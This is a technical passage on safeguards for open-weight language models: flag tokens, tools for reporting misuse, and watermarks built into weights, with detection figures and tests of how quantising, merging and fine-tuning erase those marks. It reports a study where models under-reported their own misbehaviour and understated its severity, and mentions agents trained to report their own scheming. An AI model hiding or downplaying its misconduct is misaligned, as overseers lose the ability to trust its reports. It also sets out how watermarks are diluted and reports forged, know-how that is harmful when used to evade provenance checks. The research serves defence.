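A flag token, like a guard model's verdict, has no effect until a program acts on it. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that a company runs the model, checks the flag's probability and filters the response before the user sees it. They exclude people who have the weights, because a harmful response "can be used whether it is flagged or not". The training makes this limit unavoidable because D_after is designed to keep the text after the flag the same, so people with the weights can still get the harmful answer that the original model would have given.

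The method fits open-weight models better when a company downloads the model and offers it to customers through a website, because the company is then in the position that Xhonneux and colleagues assume. It can read the probabilities on its own server, block or review flagged responses, and keep the flag hidden from customers. The weights already contain the detector, so the company doesn't need memory for a second model.

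Someone who runs the model privately and wants to use the flag needs an inference program that supports it. The program has to identify the flag token, read its probability, compare that with a threshold and respond, for example by showing a warning. A program without this support might treat the flag like any other special token and leave it out of the displayed text. A developer who wants the flag to help ordinary users would therefore have to publish the token's meaning and a recommended threshold, and persuade the makers of popular programs to support them.

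The researchers also warn that operators could use the same technique for censorship, much as they could with a guard model's categories.

### Reporting through a tool call

A developer might go further and train a model to report misuse. Many assistant models can use tools, which are functions, such as a web search or a calculator, that the inference program offers them. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and the information to send. The program recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A tool for reporting misuse might take a category of harm, a summary and a quotation from the conversation.

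Researchers have studied such tools mainly for reporting a model's own misbehaviour, not a user's. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, tools for alerting an AI or human monitor. They set up 150 tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as copying a leaked answer or tailoring advice to a user's age. A separate model, GPT-5, read each full session and judged whether there was something to report.

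When the tools were optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as warranting a report. Requiring at least one tool call raised the number of reports to 87% of the number warranted, and offering a reward raised it to 147%, so some of the reports were unnecessary. The models also understated severity. Across all the conditions, they labelled 474 of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity as low, and they never labelled a case as high.

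Golchin and Wetter did not train the models to report, but training can help. They describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained AI agents to call a tool when they were scheming, or secretly working against their instructions. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. A developer could presumably train a model to report users' misuse in the same way, although it may be harder for the model to judge a user's intentions from a conversation than to judge its own actions.

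Even with perfect training, the call is only text until the holder's inference program executes it. The model also can't check what happened to a report, because it receives only the result that the program adds to the conversation. In one of Golchin and Wetter's tests, the software blocked the first two calls to a tool and returned a message that the tool wasn't working, and in most runs the model then tried another monitor. A program could just as easily confirm a report that it never sent.

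The developer would also have trouble trusting the reports that did arrive. A tool call contains nothing that only the model could have written, so anyone who knew the format could send a report about an invented conversation. Signing reports with a secret key wouldn't solve this on a private machine, since the key would have to be stored there. A company that runs the model on its own server can avoid both problems, because it controls the program that executes the calls and can compare each report with its logs.

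### Flagging in base models

Flagging is harder to define for a base model, which only continues text. A developer can judge an assistant's response by whether it helps the user do something harmful, but a base model receives no request and has no separate assistant role. An opening that describes a poisoning could belong to a crime novel, a medical report or a set of instructions, and the model may not be able to classify it until it has generated more text.

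The developer therefore has to define harm as a property of the text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), for example, describes a classifier that labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. The topical label is for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful themselves, such as a history of a massacre. A model that ignored this distinction would flag much of journalism, history and fiction.

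Responsibility for harmful text is also harder to assign because a base model treats the prompt and its own continuation as one document. If a moderator pastes in a hateful post to classify it, the flag's probability may rise because of the post, even though the model has written nothing harmful. A program could check only new tokens, but the model's predictions for those tokens still depend on the prompt.

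Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built flagging into a base model with 1.7 billion weights. They scored the web pages in its training data for risk from 0 to 5, and inserted a special token at random positions in the passages identified as unsafe, with the number of insertions set to 5% of the passage's length. The model learned to associate the token with harmful material in general, without needing examples of requests and answers. The researchers also rewrote some of the harmful pages as educational text and added examples of refusals and moral lessons.

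Maini and colleagues used the token to steer the model away from harm, not to report it. In their method, the inference program calculates how likely the token is to come next after each of several possible continuations. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the token and chooses from the rest.

To test their base model, the researchers turned harmful requests into openings for it to continue. It produced harmful continuations 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a base model with ordinary training. The improvement comes from all the changes to the training data, so it doesn't show how well the token works alone. The researchers measured how often the model wrote harmful text, but not how accurately the token identified it.

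They also tested whether developers need to add the token this early. After they turned the models into assistants and fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model that had seen the token from the start. The rate was about 30% for a model that had ordinary first-stage training and saw the token only during later fine-tuning. Some of that gap may come from the rewritten pages and added lessons, which had reduced the rate to 20% without the token.

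Most people who download a base model plan to train it further. When Maini and colleagues turned theirs into an assistant, they included some tagged harmful responses in the new training data so that the token would keep its meaning. Other developers who start from the same base model may not know about the token or may have no reason to preserve it.

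## Watermarks carried in the weights

A developer who trains a model to flag harm must first define harm, which is especially difficult for a base model. A watermark avoids that problem by marking everything the model writes. It gives the model a slight, secret preference for some words over others, which readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect in a long enough text. The inference program applies most text watermarks as it chooses tokens. The best known, the green-list watermark, is also the basis of several watermarks that developers can put into the weights.

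### The green-list test

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list watermark in 2023. At each step, the inference program uses a secret key and the last few tokens, often just the last one, to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. The split looks random, but the same key and tokens always produce it. The program then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token before calculating the probabilities.

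In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the second token has a probability of about 11%. If it is the only green token and δ is 2, its score rises to 4 and its probability to about 49%. The boost has less effect when one token is already very likely. If "Paris" is red with a probability of 92%, green tokens total 2% and the other tokens are red, the same boost still leaves "Paris" at about 82%. The watermark is therefore weak in text that leaves little choice of words, such as arithmetic or a quotation.

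The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to work out the green list at each position in a text, then counts how many tokens are green. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text, where each token has a chance γ of being green. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 80, z is about 4.9. About one in two million unmarked texts would score that high.

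For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is z = 2.33, or 65 green tokens out of 200. For the same share of green tokens, z is higher in a longer text. When 40% of the tokens are green, z is about 2.4 for a 50-token text and about 6.9 for a 400-token text.

Repetition can distort the count because a stock phrase gets the same result each time it appears. The detector should therefore count each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) also divides z by a correction factor slightly below 1. The green list has a fixed size, so if one token is green after a given word, every other token is very slightly less likely to be green. The original formula leaves out this effect, which makes it a little more cautious.

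### Why the sampling rule fails on downloaded models

Watermarking through a sampling rule works when a company serves its own model. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that text from future Claude models would contain a watermark made of imperceptible changes in word choice (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*).

A sampling rule can't enforce a watermark on a downloaded model. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, point out that the holder has the model's original probabilities and can sample from them directly. The resulting text has no watermark and is just as good, because the weights never changed. An open-source program that applied a green-list watermark would also reveal its key, since the program would have to contain the key and the same key is used to detect the mark.

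The developer therefore has to change the weights, through training or direct editing, so that the model's own probabilities favour the marked tokens. Any ordinary inference program will then produce marked text, from a base model or an assistant.

### Training a model on green lists

Chenchen Gu and colleagues used training in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their method is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher here is the original model with the green-list rule applied to its probabilities. The student starts as a copy of the original and learns to produce the teacher's boosted probabilities without the rule. Training minimises this loss over a large set of texts:

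L = Σₜ D( W(P(· | x before t), key) ‖ Q(· | x before t) )

P gives the original model's probabilities for the next token, W applies the green-list boost, and Q gives the student's probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference also used in training flag tokens. If the boost raises a token's probability from 11% to 49% after a certain word, the student learns to give it about 49% there. In a simpler version, the teacher generates many watermarked texts and the student trains on them without using the teacher's probabilities.

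The detector is unchanged and needs only the key, but the student has to memorise something close to a random table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 green lists if the list depends only on the previous token, and vastly more if it depends on two tokens. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used AUC to measure how well students learn such rules. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A student trained on a two-token rule with δ = 2 reached an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

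A stronger boost is easier to learn but damages the text more. When Xue and colleagues raised δ from 1 to 2, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.99, but perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a lower value usually means more natural text. A perplexity of 5 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

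### Noise on the output biases

A developer can also add a watermark without any training. In some models, the score of token i has the form:

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

Unlike the values vⱼ, the bias bᵢ does not depend on the text so far, so raising it makes token i more likely at every position. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) add to each bias a random number Δᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers is the secret key.

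To test a text, the detector adds up the Δ values of the distinct tokens in it. If S is the set of distinct tokens, the detector flags the text when S is large enough and:

Σ Δᵢ ≥ τε²|S|

Here τ is a constant that sets the threshold. The ε² comes from the expected signal, since noise of this kind makes the average Δ of the chosen tokens about ε² when a model chooses among many equally likely tokens. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, a marked text would have a sum of about 25, while an unmarked text would have a sum near 0, with a standard deviation of 5. Real text gives the model less choice, so the actual signal is weaker.

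The standard deviation of this sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a true z-score would be the sum divided by ε√|S|, where ε is the standard deviation of the noise and |S| is the number of tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues divide the sum by ε|S| instead, so the value they present as a z-score is not one.

The size of each Δ helps with detection. Christ and colleagues also tried a detector that only counted tokens with a positive Δ, much as a green-list detector would, and it caught significantly fewer marked texts.

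### The removal theorem

Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove this watermark without ruining the model. They treat the n output biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, as a point in n-dimensional space. Adding the watermark moves the point by about ε√n. Under their theorem, an attacker who stays within εn/√(log n) of the original biases has a negligible chance of removing the mark. The attacker would therefore have to make a change nearly √n times as large as the developer's, where √n is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

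To remove the mark, an attacker has to move the biases back towards their original values. The proof assumes the attacker doesn't know which direction that is. In 50,000 dimensions, a step in a random direction makes almost no progress in any particular one, so the attacker needs an enormous step, which scrambles the model's word choices.

This first result covers a detector that compares the model's biases with the originals. A further theorem covers the detector that works from text alone. Together they depend on several assumptions:

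- The attacker's best guess at the original biases is the published ones, with a normally distributed error. An attacker with a copy of the original model could simply use it.
- The quality of the model falls as its biases move away from the originals.
- For detection from text, the attacker changes only the output biases. Christ and colleagues argue that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the result to learn how to change the biases, but they leave a formal proof to future work.
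- The text has enough distinct tokens, and at enough steps the model was choosing among tokens of similar probability. The proof also treats the noise on different tokens in a response as independent, and assumes that the attacker's changes barely affect the sum that turns scores into probabilities.

The theorem's assumption about the attacker's knowledge fails for many popular models. Xue and colleagues note that the standard software for LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models includes no biases in the output layer. A developer would have to add them, so an attacker who knew the usual design would know that the original values were zero, and the theorem would not apply.

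The guarantee is also weaker for texts of ordinary length. The proof limits the chance of missing a marked text to exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and T = 125, that limit is about 36%. Most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

The experiments used two base models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, to write stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of the marked responses from the smaller model. Christ and colleagues had another model rate the text out of 100. Unmarked responses averaged about 60, and the researchers report similar quality with the watermark. They left out responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens, so very short or repetitive text might escape detection.

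### Noise on existing weights

GaussMark, by Adam Block and colleagues, needs no extra biases. The developer chooses some of the model's existing weights, adds a small random number to each, and keeps those numbers as the key. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, give its test statistic as:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the list of random numbers, and σ is their standard deviation. The gradient g lists how much a small increase in each chosen weight would raise the original model's log probability for the text. The angle brackets mean that the detector multiplies each number in ξ by the matching number in g and adds the products. ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the marked model wrote the text, the text should contain many choices that the random numbers made more likely, so ξ and g should tend to point the same way.

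For example, suppose a developer marked only two weights (real marks use far more), with noise of 0.01 and 0.02 and σ = 0.01. If the gradient for a text is (3, 4), its length is 5 and ψ is (0.03 + 0.08) / 0.05, or 2.2. For any unmarked text, the numerator has a standard deviation of exactly σ‖g‖, so ψ follows a standard normal distribution and the developer can set an exact false positive rate.

The detector needs the key and the original model, which it runs on each text to compute the gradient. Sources disagree about whether it also needs the prompt. Xue and colleagues class GaussMark as a method that needs it, and the original formula includes it. Zhao and colleagues leave it out in their experiments, since someone who finds a text online rarely knows what prompt produced it. Leaving out the prompt can weaken the signal but doesn't raise the false positive rate, because the key is unrelated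 to unmarked text either way.

Adding more noise makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average divergence between the marked and original models is at most Cσ²d, where d is the number of marked weights and C is a constant that depends on the model. The detector's miss rate falls exponentially as d grows, at a speed that depends on σ.

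Zhao and colleagues' own method, MarkTune, starts with weak GaussMark noise, then trains the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes texts and gets a reward equal to ψ, minus a penalty for poor writing. Such training usually penalises a model for moving away from its original version, but they found that this cancelled the benefit, since strengthening the mark requires moving away. They instead penalise the model for departing from human text or from a stronger model in the same family. On two models and two writing tasks, MarkTune gave better text than GaussMark at the same level of detection, and came close to the detection rates of strong sampling watermarks.

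### OpenStamp and OpenMark

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) returns to green lists but builds the rule for choosing them into the model's final layer. It adds to that layer the product of three matrices, or grids of numbers. One rearranges the model's internal values so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Another uses the result to choose among a fixed number of green lists, and the last raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. A paraphrase should lead to a similar list, which helps the watermark survive rewording. The choice is approximate, so the model often mixes several lists.

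The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and original models:

LLR = (1/T) Σₜ log(P_marked(xₜ) / P_original(xₜ))

If the marked model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the original does, the score is about 0.095. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the score is not a formal statistical test. An unmarked text's typical score depends on who or what wrote it, so the developer has to choose a threshold from examples. A threshold that suits novels may produce too many false alarms on reports.

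OpenStamp's detector needs both the original model and the watermarked one, but not the prompt. The original must stay secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the change. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

OpenMark, which Xue and colleagues introduce in *OpenMarkX*, deals with students that learn the green lists badly. In one of their tests, the AUC fell from 0.99 for the teacher to 0.84 for the student, partly because the detector still tested for the teacher's exact rule. OpenMark instead trains the student together with a small network, so the rule becomes one that the student can learn. The network takes roughly the last ten words and produces a boost or a reduction for each token. Training could otherwise make the task trivial by shrinking every boost to zero, so a penalty keeps the boosts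 above a minimum size and balances them across the vocabulary.

The detection score is the average boost that the network assigns to the tokens in a text. The threshold is set so that 99% of a set of 200-token human-written texts score below it. Detection requires the small network and the text-reading model attached to it, but not the language model or the prompt.

### Detection before anyone changes the model

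| Method | What carries the mark | What the detector needs | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | Weights changed by training | Key | 89% and 98% |
| Christ and colleagues | Added noise on output biases | Key | At least 80% with ε ≥ 0.5 |
| GaussMark | Noise on existing weights | Key and original model | 64% and 40% |
| MarkTune | GaussMark noise plus training | Key and original model | Close to strong sampling watermarks |
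| OpenStamp | Change to the final layer | Marked and original models | At least 99% |
| OpenMark | Weights changed by training | Small detector network | 92% |

Bakshi and colleagues measured the percentages for the distilled green list and GaussMark on two models with about 7 billion weights, using one of three collections of text. On the same collection, the ordinary green-list rule, applied during sampling, caught more than 99% of the texts. GaussMark's results varied widely between runs, and they say that choosing the weights and the amount of noise takes careful tuning. On another collection, GaussMark caught about 85% of the texts from one model.

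The other figures come from each method's developers, who used different models and texts, so small differences between rows mean little. OpenStamp and OpenMark each performed best in their own developers' comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues report minimal loss of text quality. Xue and colleagues report perplexity about 20% lower than with the strongest earlier method they tested.

Several of these methods can therefore mark an unmodified model's output well enough to be useful, but their detection rates can fall sharply after the model is fine-tuned or merged with another.

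### What a match establishes

A watermark match is evidence that a text came from a particular model. Xue and colleagues call this "model-level provenance". It doesn't show that the text is harmful, since a poem and a phishing email from the same model have the same mark. It also doesn't identify the user, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights. Telling copies apart requires a separate fingerprint for each.

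A watermark is useful as a hook only after somebody has found a suspicious text by other means. If a platform found thousands of similar political posts, for example, the developer could test whether its model had written them. Testing the posts together would give a much stronger signal than testing them one at a time. Investigators could then learn which model the campaign used, but they would still need account records or other evidence to find the people behind it.

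Only someone with the detector can test for the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the developer offer the detector as an online service, which keeps the original model private but requires everyone else to trust the developer's answers. Failure to find the watermark proves little, since whoever produced the text may have used another model or rewritten the output.

Watermark tests can also lead to false accusations by flagging human writing. With the green-list test, a threshold of z = 4.9 would wrongly flag fewer than one in a million human-written essays, but it would also miss many short watermarked texts.

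Forgery is also a concern with hosted models, because someone who learned to imitate the watermark could make harmful text appear to come from the company's service. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues consider this less serious for open-weight models. Anyone who can run the model can already make it write harmful text with a genuine watermark, so no one can tell from a match whether the developer approved the text.

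### Marks limited to certain subjects

Investigators would learn more from a watermark that appeared only in harmful text. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues have come closest to this so far, by training models to use a green-list watermark on one subject and write normally on everything else. They mainly wanted to let developers recognise their own models behind other companies' services, and their main example was French text.

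The training has two parts. On French text, the student learns the boosted probabilities of a green-list teacher, as in ordinary distillation. On other text, a penalty discourages the student from giving any token a higher probability than the original model did:

L_other = Σₜ Σᵢ max(Q(i) − P(i), 0)

Q is the student's probability for token i at step t, and P is the original model's. The penalty counts only increases in probability, but because probabilities add up to 1, it is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical.

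The separation worked well. In a model trained to mark mathematics, the detector found no mark in 3,000 answers on other subjects, 1,000 each on code, medicine and general topics. The method also worked on a base model, with health as the marked subject.

The watermark lowered the quality of answers in the marked subject, French. With δ = 4, a separate model's ratings of an 8-billion-weight Llama model's French answers fell from 6.90 to 4.82 out of 10, while its ratings of general answers fell only from 6.86 to 6.64. The Llama model's score on a French knowledge test barely changed, from 64% to 63%, so the watermark worsened its written French but left its factual knowledge nearly intact. A lower δ reduces the damage but makes the watermark harder to detect.

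In a smaller experiment with harmful content as the subject, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on harmful texts. They then bypassed its refusals of 300 harmful requests and collected 200-token responses. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 50% of the harmful responses. It flagged fewer than 1% of the model's responses to ordinary instructions, so the mark was essentially absent from them.

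Unlike a flag token, this watermark works without support from the inference program. It is part of the word choice, so it remains when someone copies the text into an email or a post. It also lowers the quality of mainly harmful text, which matters little to most users.

But missing half of the harmful responses is a serious weakness. If one response in a thousand were harmful, as few as one flag in twenty might be correct. Longer texts would help, since the typical z-score doubles when a text is four times as long and the signal is equally strong. The harmless prompts were also ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell from harmful ones. News reports about bombings or advice on avoiding poisons would be a harder test.

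The same researchers also trained a model to mark its text after a special token. The detector caught more than 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and without the token the model produced almost no marked text. They also trained a model with four such tokens, each with its own key, which a developer might use for four categories of harm. The detection rate for this model fell to an average of 50%, and the detector for one key sometimes responded to text marked with another.

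### Side effects on answers and refusals

A watermark that makes a model even slightly favor some tokens can change its answers. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) compares watermarks on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Several reduced accuracy by 1.7% to 40.2% on a LLaMA-2 model and by 0.3% to 64.5% on a Mistral model. Each answer is a single letter, so boosting the wrong letter once can make a correct answer wrong.

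Some watermarks, such as Google DeepMind's sampling watermark SynthID-Text, caused little or no loss. SynthID-Text almost always left such short answers unchanged, which protected accuracy but meant that they carried hardly any mark.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes a test of SynthID-Text on longer text from two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked each model 500 open-ended questions and generated answers with and without the watermark from the same random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. They also generated unmarked answers from a different seed to measure how much two ordinary runs differ. For both models, the watermark's effect on prose quality, judged against that difference, stayed within every limit the researchers had set.

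A watermarked model that still writes well may not refuse the same requests as the unmarked one. *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026 by Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, compared runs of six models with and without the SynthID-Text watermark. It reported that the watermark affected whether models refused harmful requests, whether those refusals held up under prompt injection, which tools the models called and what information they sent to those tools. For some models, the watermark changed more decisions than a change of temperature did.

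Blanco (2026) gives some of Lasso's figures in *Watermarking IA*. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the share of decisions that changed rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection. The largest increase in compliance with harmful requests was 12.5 percentage points.

The effects depended on the model and the secret key, and they might not show up in average scores. If a watermark turned ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, the refusal rate would stay the same even though 20 decisions had changed. Lasso therefore compared the runs prompt by prompt as well as in total.

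These results are consistent with Lasso's use of a version of SynthID-Text that its designers call non-distortionary. The term means that, averaged over all possible keys, the probability of each token stays the same, but a company that uses one key gets one particular pattern of choices. A refusal can depend on whether the first word is "Sorry" or "Sure", so a different choice there can change the whole response.

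Lasso tested a watermark applied during sampling, so its figures don't directly apply to marks in the weights. Those marks could have a larger effect, since most of them deliberately change the model's probabilities. A developer who adds one should retest refusals and tool use on the marked weights, with the key it plans to release, because the earlier tests were run on a different model from the one people will download.

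## What happens to weight watermarks when the model is modified

If quantising, merging or fine-tuning a watermarked model erases its watermark, much of the text from that release will be unmarked, even if nobody tried to remove the watermark.

### The ETH Zurich tests

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested in 2025 whether weight watermarks remain detectable after a model is modified. They searched the research literature and popular models on Hugging Face for the most common modifications, then applied them to watermarked copies of Llama 2 7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights. Each modified copy wrote 200-token continuations of 100 news-style passages, and the detectors ran at a false positive rate of 5%. To test merging, they combined the watermarked model with the unmarked original.

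| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Noise on output biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half the weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Merge with 30% unmarked model | 82% | 82% | 98% |
| Even merge | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merge with 90% unmarked model | 4% | 10% | 35% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
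| 2,500 steps of the same | 22% | 29% | 23% |

With only 100 texts per test, a figure near 50% could be wrong by about 10 points either way, so the gap between 35% and 48% is uncertain, but the fall from 99% is too large to be sampling error. The detectors flag 5% of unmarked text, so a detection rate of 4% means the mark is effectively gone.

Each fine-tuning step used 32 passages of 512 tokens, so 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions that developers use to train a base model. Fine-tuning with LoRA modules, which make smaller changes to the weights, did less damage, but the distilled watermark still fell to 76% after 500 steps and 52% after 2,500.

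A detection rate of 35% is of little use for judging a single text. If one in a hundred texts checked came from the fine-tuned model, only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. A large collection is easier to judge, because the detector would flag about 35 of every 100 posts from that model, compared with about five by chance alone.

### Why compression spares the mark

Quantisation replaces a model's weights with lower-precision numbers that stay close to the originals, so that the model behaves as it did before. Some methods also use sample text to keep the model's internal values close. The watermark is a pattern in the model's probabilities, so a method that preserves the probabilities also preserves the watermark. The same applies to pruning, which shrinks a model by setting the less important weights to zero.

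At a stricter false positive rate of 1%, Bakshi and colleagues similarly found that quantising two models changed the detection rates of four watermarks by no more than about four percentage points. In tests by Xue and colleagues, however, OpenMark's detection rate fell from 92% to 77% with one 8-bit method but only to 91% with one 4-bit method, so developers should test the formats that people are likely to use.

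### How merging dilutes the mark

Suppose the original weights are θ₀ and the watermark adds a change d, so that the marked weights are θ₀ + d. If somebody averages the two models and gives the original a share t, the result is:

(1 − t)(θ₀ + d) + tθ₀ = θ₀ + (1 − t)d

An even merge therefore keeps half of the change. The signal in the text gets weaker, though perhaps not by exactly half, because a model's output isn't proportional to its weights.

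Gloaguen and colleagues used a variant called spherical interpolation, or SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_marked + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₀

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. When the models are very similar, the angle is small and the result is close to a plain average. The watermark that adds noise to the output biases is a special case, because the original Llama model has no output biases and the formula treats them as zeros. The researchers set Ω to 90 degrees in this case, which makes sin Ω equal to 1 and leaves:

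merged noise = sin((1 − t) × 90°) × original noise

At t = 0.5, this is sin 45°, so the noise shrinks to about 71% of its original size. At t = 0.9, it shrinks to about 16%.

In the earlier example of this watermark, a marked text with 100 distinct tokens scored about 25, while unmarked texts scored near 0 with a standard deviation of 5. After an even merge, the marked text would score about 18, or 3.5 standard deviations above zero. A 5% false positive rate requires only about 1.64 standard deviations, which helps explain why this watermark did so well in the merging tests. A plain average would have halved the noise and lowered the score to 2.5 standard deviations.

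Merging a marked model with the unmarked original is harsher on the watermark than most real merges. People usually merge models from the same family, and if the developer published only marked weights, all of those models would normally descend from them.

### How fine-tuning overwrites the mark

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its training text, which normally has no watermark. If Q(i) is the model's probability for token i in some context, and R(i) is how often that token comes next in the training text, the average slope of the usual training loss with respect to the token's score is:

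∂L / ∂zᵢ = Q(i) − R(i)

The slope is zero only when the model's probability for a token equals the token's frequency in the training text. In the earlier green-list example, the watermark raised a token's probability from 11% to 49%. If the token follows 11% of the time in ordinary text, the slope is 0.38. Training on that text lowers the token's score until the boost is gone, reversing the distillation that added the watermark.

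Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning a marked model on three kinds of text. Ordinary text and text that favoured red tokens both made the watermark much harder to detect, while text with the same watermark preserved it. They concluded that training on red tokens is the main cause of the loss.

They also compared the total weight change from ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics with the direction that would erase the watermark fastest. After 300 steps, the cosine similarity between them was 0.0048, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That is small, but about 440 times what a random change would typically produce. Most of the change was for the new task, but a small part of it consistently pushed the weights toward erasing the watermark.

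A detector might also fail because fine-tuning has altered the watermark without erasing it. To check, Xue and colleagues retrained OpenMark's detector on the modified model. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, retraining the detector raised the detection rate from 17% to 29%, at a 1% false positive rate. The rate before fine-tuning was 92%, so most of the signal had disappeared.

How much a watermark weakens depends on the subject of the new training text. When Gloaguen and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model on mathematics instead of general text, the distilled watermark's detection rate on news-style passages was still 75% after 500 steps and 55% after 2,500. None of the watermarks held up well when the same models answered mathematics questions. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will probably use it for mathematics, so a test on news can make a watermark look more durable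 than it will be in practice.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

Training a base model to be an assistant affects its watermark as any other fine-tuning would, and it changes the kind of text that people will most often ask the model to write.

Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning watermarked copies of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They tested the models on news-style passages and on answers to new instructions, at a false positive rate of 1%.

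| Watermark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Noise on output biases | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

The detector missed 91% of the answers with the distilled watermark, but someone who tested only the news-style text would conclude that the watermark had survived. The two best methods differ by one point on answers, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

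A developer that publishes an assistant can avoid this loss by adding the watermark after its own final stage of training, but it can't do this for assistants that other people build from its base model. The experiment with watermarked training text suggests that those people could preserve the watermark by training on watermarked answers. They would need a reason to do this, and the developer's help to produce the answers.

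These tests also covered only training on example answers. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, which Gloaguen and colleagues left out because it was much less common among people who modify open models.

### Starting with a stronger mark

Strengthening a watermark before fine-tuning can leave more of it afterward. MarkTune does this for GaussMark through further training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned marked models with LoRA on general web text and found that MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than GaussMark's or the distilled watermark's, and was still higher after 1,500 steps because it had started higher.

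Longer distillation can also help a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on about 40 million or 9 billion tokens of watermarked predictions, then fine-tuned them on general text for 2,500 steps. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 47% of texts from the first model and 63% from the second. The benefit levelled off well before 9 billion tokens.

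They also trained a model from scratch on watermarked predictions, so that it never learned from unmarked text first. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still caught 91% of its general text, compared with 81% for an existing model that had received the same amount of watermark training. After fine-tuning on general text, however, it did slightly worse than the existing model. A developer could use this approach for a new base model but would have to build the watermark into the most expensive stage of training, and results from GPT-2 may not apply to much larger models.

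Xue and colleagues saw larger gains when they increased OpenMark's training data from 32 million to 160 million tokens. At a 5% false positive rate, detection after 1,500 steps of mathematics fine-tuning rose from 29% to 72%, and detection after an even merge rose from 49% to 69%. Perplexity also rose, from 4.0 to 5.3, so the text became less natural by that measure.

### Training against an estimated erasing change

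OpenMark also tries to make the watermark survive later fine-tuning. During training, it estimates which small change to the weights would do most to erase the watermark, then makes the model less sensitive to that change.

To find the change, Xue and colleagues use an inverted teacher that favours the tokens the watermark normally discourages. The loss L_anti measures how far the model is from this teacher, so a fall in L_anti means that the watermark is weakening. The full training loss is:

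L = L_mark + β [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − αg / ‖g‖)]

L_mark is the loss term that trains the ordinary watermark into the model, and θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient g is the direction in which L_anti rises fastest, so subtracting a step of length α along it simulates a change that erases the watermark. The expression in square brackets is how much L_anti would fall after that step. Training penalises a large fall, and β sets the size of the penalty.

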